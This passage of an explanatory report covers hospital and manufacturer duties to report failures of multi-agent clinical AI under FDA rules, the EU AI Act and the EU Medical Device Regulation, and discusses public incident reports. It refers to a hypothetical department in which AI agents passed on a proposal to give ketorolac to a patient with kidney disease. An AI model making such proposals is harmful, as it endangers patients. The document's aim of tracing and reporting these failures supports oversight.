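The FDA's medical device reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803) cover software that counts as a medical device. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, a hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown.

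Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The deadline is five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports.

If the doctor had rejected the ketorolac proposal, the hospital would have had no duty to report the near miss, although it could have done so voluntarily. The manufacturer would have had to report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury, but it might not have known about it unless the hospital told it. Hospitals should therefore report near misses to their suppliers even when the law does not require it.

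These rules are poorly suited to a workflow with several suppliers, because the fault may lie in the connection between two products that each worked as designed, and some of the agents may not count as devices. The hospital should send its report, with the relevant part of the trace, to every supplier involved.

#### European Union

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point to the Act's requirements for risk management, automatic logging and human oversight, which are central to investigating a failure. Hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if they find a serious risk.

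Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation still applies during the delay. It requires manufacturers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a person's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

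#### Public reports of incidents

In 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, a public example of a hospital stopping a clinical model. The case involved a surge of alerts and a single predictive model, not an error traced through several agents. Salehi et al. and Dellibarda Varela et al. analyse hypothetical or simulated failures.

It is therefore unclear whether any public report describes harm to a real patient from language-model agents that passed clinical work to one another. A lack of reports would be only weak evidence of safety, because few hospitals seem to use such systems for diagnosis or treatment, and a report that names a single product may not mention the other agents. In the invented department, the official record might contain only the fact that a doctor gave ketorolac to a patient with kidney disease.
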